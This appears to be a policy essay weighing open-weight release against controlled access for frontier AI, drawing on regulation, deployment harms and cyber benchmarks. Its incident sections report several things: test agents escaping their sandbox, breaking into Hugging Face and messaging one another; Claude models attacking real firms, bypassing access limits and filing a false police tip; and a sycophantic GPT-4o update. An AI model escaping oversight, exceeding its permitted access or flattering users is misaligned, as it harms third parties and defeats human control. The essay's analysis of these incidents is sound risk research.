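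The order gave officials 60 days to design a classified test of cybersecurity abilities and decide which scores would make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, whom the two sides choose together, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that a government centre for AI standards already had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Diana Kelley of the security company Noma argued that a voluntary process without clear thresholds and real consequences "could look reassuring without materially reducing risk" (quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA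 Classified Role Over Frontier Models*).

Ten days after signing this voluntary order, the administration used export law to force Fable 5 offline. The order does not require American developers to test a model before release, but the government can still make them take it offline afterwards.

The European Union's binding AI Act exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of systemic-risk models, open or closed, must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. According to Tse and colleagues, a company that substantially changes somebody else's model can become legally responsible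 for it as a provider. The Act does not require developers to get official approval before release.

China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. In a 2025 review, Özcan and colleagues found that the rules dealt mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected abilities.

### Tests without an agreed threshold

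None of these laws settles how dangerous a model must be before its developer should keep the weights private. The EU's threshold measures the computing power used in training, and exceeding it brings extra duties but not a ban. The American threshold is classified, so the public can't debate it. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open weights.

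One company can publish what another would withhold. In 2025 OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become, and released gpt-oss after concluding that this version was no more dangerous than existing models. If gpt-oss had failed the test, OpenAI could have withheld only its own model. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. Those models may have been just as safe, but the public had to take that on trust.

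Experts may struggle to agree on a threshold. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, by the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. Both found that making such a weapon still took considerable expertise. But the National Academies focused on specialised design tools and found that these could not yet create a pandemic pathogen by themselves, so their report suggests watching for changes. RAND warned that general-purpose models were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology, and its report suggests acting soon.

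Özcan and colleagues answer that safety institutes can start with shared tests instead of waiting for a formal international standard. American and British institutes tested an open model, Kimi K3, together in July 2026. The Batch reports that the model ran code of its choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, on none of 41 hacking tasks, while the most capable closed models, tested without safeguards, did so on an average of 20. Governments could publish a limit between 0 and 20 before the next model arrives. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, and a low score might be misleading because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. But a developer would know beforehand what counts as failure, and the public could see whether it released the model anyway.

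## Harms, accidents and benefits so far

Altman's trade assumes that when widely used AI does harm, somebody notices, the developer fixes it, and the remaining damage is small compared with the benefits. The public has used ChatGPT since November 2022, which is long enough to check parts of this assumption. Researchers have measured some benefits in controlled studies, but most evidence about harms comes from lawsuits, regulators, campaigners and developers. That evidence usually shows that something happened, but not how often.

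### Benefits in a simulation, a clinic and a classroom

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* about a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose which questions to ask and which tests to order. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system diagnosed 83% correctly. 박 (2026) reported in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, on the news site iNews24, that doctors scored 36% with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without them. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

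The gap is large, but the comparison was tilted in the machine's favour because the doctors were internists and general practitioners. As the technology site TechCrunch pointed out, a hospital would give cases this difficult to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, to study the system with real patients.

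An earlier study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, did follow real patients. Their 2025 report covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Some clinicians had an AI tool that read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without the tool. But patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better afterwards. OpenAI helped run this study of its own product, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

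A trial by Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025, shows that the design of a chatbot can strongly affect how much students learn. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. They did not think they had done worse, so asking them would not have revealed the harm. The hint-giving version largely prevented this loss.

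These results support wide use of some AI tools, but they provide less evidence about wide access to the most capable models. Patients in Nairobi benefited because their clinicians had the tool, and the patients did not need to use it themselves. The hint-giving tutor ran on GPT-4, which many later models outperform. None of the studies compares a society in which everyone can use a frontier model with one in which only vetted users can.

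### The update that flattered everyone

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It agreed with users and praised them whether or not they were right, and people soon posted examples of it applauding terrible ideas. OpenAI later wrote that the update had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April, began restoring the previous version the next day, and finished about 24 hours later.

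This is close to an ideal case for learning through release, because users found a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed and the company corrected it for everyone within days. But OpenAI's explanation, published on 2 May, suggests that users' approval had also helped to cause the fault. Some of the company's expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, because it had no specific test for sycophancy and the users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. It had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this had weakened the restraints on flattery.

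OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches, but it could not withdraw advice that people had already taken. Nobody measured how many users stopped a medicine, left a job or broke with a relative because ChatGPT had encouraged them that weekend.

Users don't always push developers towards safer models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people protested at losing a chatbot they had grown attached to, and the company quickly restored it for paying customers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

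### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later talked to it about his distress. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update. His parents found the conversations afterwards and sued OpenAI on 26 August. They alleged that the chatbot had discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nobody intervened.

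OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the suit that November, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. But on the day his parents sued, the company had publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls on 29 September and began estimating users' ages in January 2026 to give teenagers a more restricted service.

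OpenAI introduced the parental controls 171 days after Adam Raine's death but only 34 days after the lawsuit. That timing suggests that the suit and the publicity around it sped up the release, though OpenAI may already have been working on some of the controls. Other families sued in November, and California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

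A lawsuit is evidence about one person, and the two sides disagree about what caused the death. The most useful wider figure is OpenAI's estimate, from October 2025, that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been suicidal anyway, and some may have got help through the chatbot, so the figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. But at that scale, a small change in how the model responds could matter to many people.

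OpenAI reported at the same time that its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. These percentages measure the model's replies, so they don't show whether fewer people died, and every correction came too late for the Raine family.

### Grok's pictures of real people

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared nearly undressed. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. Fortune (2026) describes "a flood of sexualized images of women and children without consent" and a backlash from British and European governments.

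The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images and estimated that it had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate shows a scale of harm that individual complaints could not have revealed, but the group did not establish how many of these images were altered photographs of real people, so the number of victims is unknown.

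X first limited image generation in replies to paying subscribers, on 9 January. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend, and the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user. This came a little over two weeks after the flood of images began. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in the following weeks still obtained sexualised pictures, even after telling it that the people shown did not consent.

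This is hard to describe as learning. Apps that made fake nude pictures had existed for years, so xAI did not need to release its feature to discover how people would use it. Removing the feature also could not undo the harm, because people who had saved the pictures could keep sharing them.

### Why some corrections came faster

OpenAI corrected the flattering update in about three days, and X changed Grok in a little over two weeks, but OpenAI introduced parental controls nearly six months after Adam Raine's death. The most serious harm took the longest to correct, probably because it was the least visible. Anyone with an account could see that ChatGPT was flattering them, and Grok's pictures appeared in public, but Raine's conversations were private until his parents read them. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that developers don't always correct the worst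 harms first.

OpenAI and xAI ran these models themselves, so each could change its model for every user once it decided to. Nobody could have done that with an open-weight model, so the three cases are much better evidence for hosted access than for publishing weights.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability and ran them in an environment without direct internet access, but the agents got online and left messages for one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents mainly responsible ran on a research model that was intended only for internal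 use and was not available to the public.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to block it | An OpenAI team saw this, but leaders of the July security response did not grasp what it meant |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI closed some of the gaps and resumed testing |
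| 8 July | Got online again | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's servers and collected passwords and keys | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it |
| 16 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's internal network | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19–21 July | Gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI | An alert led OpenAI to the agents; it linked them to Hugging Face and told the public |

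The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with the company's public models and data. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

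No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They kept looking for ways to complete tasks that may have been impossible. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many agents already had the answer the test required but wrongly believed that the scoring required more. The break-in did not improve their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and refused to join, while others carried on despite recognising this.

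To respond to the attack, Hugging Face needed to analyse logs of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, which were full of real attack commands. The hosted models it tried first, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines. It finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems.

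This is a concrete benefit of open weights, and it came from a model that was already public when the attack happened. But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised having a capable model ready before an attack. After the incident, OpenAI (2026) admitted Hugging Face to its programme giving vetted defenders freer access to its models. Earlier admission might have solved the same problem.

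### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure raised the question of whether other developers had missed similar accidents. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Two of the three had not noticed the break-ins, according to a headline in Chan's report *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026). Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

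In the tests, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. In one case Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of the exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used what it learned from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real.

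Anthropic first suggested that the models had attacked because they believed everything was simulated, but it had withdrawn that explanation by September. It found that the models had tended to dismiss good evidence that the systems were real, and had been recklessly willing to keep going. When its researchers changed the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the outside systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The company's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe.

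The September report also disclosed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which Anthropic did not discover until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the break-in. A wider search of 481 million found no other case as serious. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models' rate is still high, and Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts behaviour on real systems.

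On 9 October Anthropic reported a further group of milder accidents. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on an outside server, bypassed limits on its access, or submitted a form it should not have. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

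In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted an invented tip saying it might have seen somebody near the scene. Its instructions forbade it to create accounts, buy things or enter personal data, but not to submit forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no officer acted on it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

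In another case, Claude obtained aggregate vote counts from Georgia without paying the usual fee. It did not view or change any voter registration records, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*. These harms were small, but in response Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

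### Keeping a model inside does not contain it

*Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that the July break-in came from a closed model at a leading lab, and that neither secret weights nor the lab's governance prevented it. The target also had less access to capable tools than the attacker, because OpenAI had turned off the restrictions for its own test.

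That is right about accidents. A model can do damage as soon as a developer lets it act on a computer, and tests may be the most dangerous time, because developers remove safeguards to find out what the model can do. OpenAI estimated that running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and software could make it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this kind of test. The company had monitors in July but was not running them on those tests. It found that the monitoring system it had by late August, which it had improved with hindsight, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

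The incident gives safety advocates little reason to prefer internal use to a well-guarded public service. But it gives no reason to publish the weights of such a model, since many more people could then run it without safeguards. Restricting a model reduces the number of places where an accident can start, but one can still start on the developer's own computers, where the newest models run first.

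These accidents also should not count as harms of wide use, because they would have happened even if OpenAI and Anthropic had trained and tested their models in the same way but never sold them to the public.

### How far experience can teach

The record supports iterative deployment for harms that meet three conditions: people can see them, most of those affected can recover, and the developer can stop them by changing a model on its own machines. Sycophancy fits these conditions well. OpenAI also developed safeguards from its experience with customers that would have helped in July, which counts in the company's favour.

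But there were often warning signs beforehand. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering update before its launch, and an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet more than six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Earlier apps had made the danger of Grok's image editing obvious. Wider release would not have helped much in these cases, because the main need was for someone with the authority and the incentive to act on what people already knew.

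After the July accidents, OpenAI paused part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold while it improved its safeguards. Anthropic paused some training and cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic also built a monitor that can block an attempted escape, end the task and alert a person, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Both companies learned these lessons from internal use, so a developer can learn from a model's failures without releasing it to the public.

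We can learn little from this experience about irreversible harms. Suppose developers had released 100 powerful models, each with the same independent 3% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The chance of no catastrophe would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. A hundred releases without a catastrophe are therefore fairly strong evidence against risks above 3% per release, but they are compatible with a risk of 1% or 2%, which would be intolerable if the harm were an engineered pandemic. Ruling out a risk of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 such releases.

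Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the next model is no more dangerous than the last. As with GPT-2, a clean record for weak models is little evidence that a much stronger one is safe.

Near misses partly get round this problem, because developers can learn from them without a disaster happening. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", and it did show how agents might escape human control. But there may be no near miss before a pandemic, and people who see a near miss may not understand it in time. OpenAI's agents first got online in May. The company resumed testing after the July outage without understanding what the agents had been doing, and Hugging Face noticed the resulting attack before OpenAI did.

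## Who is delayed when a model is withheld

Withholding a model prevents harm only if the people who would misuse it cannot get the same capability elsewhere. If they can, the restriction burdens only honest users. Anthropic used this argument against the June suspension order when it said that other public models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Yet it restricts Mythos 5 to vetted organisations, which makes sense only if most attackers have nothing as good. Both positions can be right because they concern different capabilities, but each depends on what attackers can get elsewhere, which somebody has to check.

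### A method for measuring added risk

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step method for assessing the marginal risk of open models for a given kind of misuse. They tried it on two cases, with the models of that time.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake intimate images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and who poses it | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target people they know and public figures |
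| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws | Photoshop and face-swapping tools existed, and one bot had made over 100,000 sexualised images |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders layer their security, run the same tools and pay people to report flaws | Platforms can remove known images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
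| 4. Look for evidence that open models add risk | No known case of attackers using open models for this | Non-experts could now fake a specific person, and had already harmed real victims |
| 5. Ask how easily new defences could cope | Defenders can use AI too, and have better access to their own systems | Nobody can withdraw the models, though platforms can act against versions built for this purpose |
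| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing the old models even if new ones are safer |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk involving software flaws but considerable risk involving fake images. Nobody can take back published weights in either case, so irreversibility alone does not determine how dangerous a release is. They also pointed out that a developer choosing between open weights and hosted access should compare the two directly, without assuming that the hosted version's safeguards work.

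Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. One study had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but people could already find such information online. Two experiments from early 2024 found that a language model did not significantly improve people's access to it. They did not infer that open models were safe. An incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show by itself that open models add risk.

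That judgement was about models like Llama 2, and the part about software flaws is out of date because open models can now exploit flaws as well as search for them. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

Evidence about actual harm has improved much less. Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still don't compare a model systematically with what people could already use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the added risk of open models as still unclear.

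Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, argued in early autumn that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos Preview, and that more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights there was little public evidence of much change. After a wave of critical flaws came to light in October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted to being nervous. A quiet month is some evidence against the worst predictions, but it is weak evidence, because attackers may need time to learn a new tool and victims often can't tell which model the attacker used.

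This method can miss the build-up of small risks that Bengio and colleagues warn about, because each release changes the baseline for the next. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared a maliciously trained gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. The comparison was cautious because the rivals were tested without such training. But once gpt-oss was public, the next developer could count it among the existing models. If twenty releases each raise a risk by 5%, together they multiply it by about 2.7.

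Marginal risk also isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out the benefits of release and covers only known dangers.

### How far open models trail closed ones

An attacker's most obvious substitute for a closed model is an open one. British and American government testers have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that leading open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

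One of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 tasks in skills such as exploiting flaws and working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The tasks ranged in difficulty from those suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to those suited to people with over ten years' experience. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

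The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack by itself. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. The simulated network also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-run company.

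The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result with other tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability and to GPT-5.2, then six months old, in general ability. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Another, CTF-Archive, is a collection of difficult hacking puzzles.

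| Model | ExploitBench score | CTF-Archive puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 was clearly behind the best closed models of the time. But CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, so a member of the public may get less from those models than the scores suggest. An attacker may get more from an older model that complies than from a newer one that refuses.

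Open models have improved since then. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

Closed models have kept improving too. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many hacking tests into one index. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that GLM-5.3 scored 160 and the two leading closed models scored 171, though they warned that some scores rest on only a few tests. Epoch's method differs from AISI's, so its slightly larger figure does not show that the gap has widened, but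 it also gives no sign that the gap kept shrinking after July.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the newest advance. Zero Energy is a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards disabled, both closed models broke into it in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

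Measures of general ability give a smaller gap, but they are a poor guide to hacking ability. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out in November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), its developer, Moonshot, had deliberately reduced its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Attackers' options therefore depend partly on what the makers of open models choose to publish. If more of them did the same, withholding a closed model would delay attackers for longer.

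If open models keep trailing by as much as they do now, a developer that withholds a model on its own can delay attackers who are able to run open models by roughly half a year. The delay could be longer if outsiders have never been able to use the model, because rivals can't then copy its abilities through distillation. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April, scored 165 on Epoch's index, and GLM-5.3 had still not matched that score in October. A spy who steals the weights doesn't have to wait for an open equivalent. All of these figures concern hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other capabilities.

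### Waiting times for attackers and defenders

A single gap also hides differences between people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal an AI model, buy access through intermediaries or train a copy on its answers. Ordinary defenders, such as small security teams and volunteer programmers, often can't do any of this. Opportunistic attackers will misuse an AI model that is easy to get but won't go to much trouble to find one.

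Suppose that adversaries find an adequate substitute for a withheld model at a rate of *S* per year, and defenders at a rate of *D*. Commey assumes that both rates stay constant over time, so the mean wait is 1/*S* years for adversaries and 1/*D* years for defenders.

At Commey's illustrative rates, *S* = 0.95 and *D* = 0.70, adversaries wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute and defenders wait 1.43 years. The restriction delays defenders about four and a half months longer than the people it is meant to stop. A defender would still find a substitute before an adversary about 42% of the time.

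Someone deciding whether to release a model may care more about what groups can do on a particular date. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−rate × *t*). Immediate release adds to what a group can do on that date only if the group would otherwise still have no substitute. The table applies this formula to the illustrative rates and to a case that Commey chose to reverse the result.

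| Group | Rate per year | Mean wait | Chance of no substitute after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries, illustrative case | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders, illustrative case | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Adversaries, reversed case | 0.2 | 5 years | 82% |
| Defenders, reversed case | 1.5 | 8 months | 22% |

If the model is equally useful to both groups, release adds more to defenders in the illustrative case. In the reversed case, it adds about 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders, because most defenders would have found a substitute anyway. This might happen if defenders could easily get vetted access, the developer guarded the weights well, and no open model was nearly as capable.

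The model may also be more useful to one side. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders do, but get five times as much use from the model. Releasing the model then helps the adversaries slightly more than the defenders, even though restricting it delays the adversaries less.

Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find their substitutes independently. This is doubtful for hacking, where the most likely substitute is an open model that both can download on the same day. The important difference is then how quickly each group can put it to use, which an extension of Commey's model allows for. With the other inputs at their illustrative values, releasing the weights immediately beats giving selected defenders a head start only if defenders put the published AI model to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries do.

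Nobody has measured *S* or *D*. AISI's figure of four to seven months measures the time between the releases of two models, not how long a particular criminal gang or hospital would need to find and use one. The argument that restriction mainly delays defenders is plausible where small organisations lack access and criminals can get round the rules, but Commey's figures illustrate it without proving it.

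### Attackers who would not look for a substitute

Comparing sophisticated adversaries with defenders leaves out the people who would attack only if it were easy. They find substitutes for a withheld model at a rate close to zero, so after a year almost none of them would have one. If the model were released, nearly all of the capability they gained would come from the release.

Suppose that a unit of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as harm in the hands of sophisticated adversaries. By Commey's formula, after one year release has added 0.50 units to the defenders and 0.39 to the adversaries, a net gain of 0.11. But opportunistic attackers gain about one unit. If they do even 11% as much harm per unit as the sophisticated adversaries, the net gain disappears, even without counting irreversible losses.

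Each of these attackers may be less dangerous than a state agency, but there could be a great many of them, and nobody knows the number. The argument that "the bad guys will get it anyway" is therefore much stronger for intelligence services and organised crime than for an angry former employee.

Even removable safeguards can deter some of these people, but CAISI's tests suggest that GLM-5.2's safeguards mostly stop those who state a malicious purpose. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used well-known tricks to get round its refusals. But when testers asked it to develop an attack without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none of the ten tasks.

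Cost and hardware can also keep casual attackers out. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, which few individuals own. But this hardware barrier excludes a small clinic as well as a teenage hacker, and it disappears if a cloud company runs the model for its customers. Some capable models are already cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full-length run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open model.

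A state that already has an equally good model is at the other extreme, because withholding another model takes nothing away from it. Withholding may also leave that state's targets without a useful defensive tool. Commey writes that restriction then makes sense only if the misuse and irreversible losses it prevents among everyone else outweigh what defenders lose.

### The chance that a head start works

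Giving selected defenders early access to a model works only if they find the flaws, fix them and install the fixes before the public release and before adversaries get a substitute.

Let *m* be the rate at which defenders finish this work and *t* the length of the head start in years. In Commey's model, the chance of success is:

*m*/(*m* + *S*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *S*)*t*))

The fraction is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries found a substitute if there were never a public release. The part in brackets is the chance that, before the release, defenders finish, adversaries find a substitute, or both.

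If *m* = 0.5, *S* = 4 and *t* = 1, defenders need two years on average, adversaries need three months, and the head start lasts a year. The head start then works only about 11% of the time. Extending it forever would hardly help, because at these speeds the chance of success can never exceed one in nine. Only faster repairs or slower adversaries would raise it much.

The length of the head start matters more when defenders are quick. Under Commey's main assumptions, defenders need a little under five months on average (*m* = 2.5) and *S* is 0.95. A year's head start then works about 70% of the time. A two-week head start, as long as Z.ai waited before publishing GLM-5.3, would work about 9% of the time.

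These chances apply to one typical deployment, so they don't measure how much of society ends up protected. Commey also leaves out the possibility that a repair fails or that a selected defender leaks the model. A developer planning a head start should therefore measure how many repairs people have installed, as well as how many organisations have access.

### Four policies in a simulation

Commey also compared four policies in a simulation that combines their benefits, the harm from attackers and the disadvantage of being unable to recall published weights. Controlled access keeps the model hosted or limited to approved users. A defender-first policy gives the model to selected defenders and publishes its weights later. The other two policies publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with minimal restrictions.

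Under Commey's main assumptions, the defender-first policy does best, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards, and controlled access comes third. Adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders in this example, but that alone doesn't make immediate release the best choice. The best head start for defenders is 1.72 years, though Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the simulation allowed.

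Commey then varied 13 of the assumptions and ran the comparison for 2,048 combinations of them.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then open weights | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Commey chose a range for each assumption and spread the combinations evenly across those ranges. Nobody knows where in those ranges the true values lie, or whether they lie inside them at all, so these shares should not be read as probabilities. For example, the 43.6% share for safeguarded open weights is not the chance that they are the right policy.

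The shares depend heavily on the ranges. Controlled access did best in only 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges, but in 32.3% with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Many results were also close. Of the defender-first policy's 642 wins, 118 were by a negligible margin.

In this simulation, the case for controlled access depends more on how many new attackers a release would create than on how soon sophisticated ones would find a substitute. Controlled access won 2.5% of combinations when the harm from opportunistic attackers was in the lowest quarter of its range, and 38.2% when it was in the highest. As adversaries' speed in finding substitutes rose from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest, the share fell from 25.3% to 12.9%.

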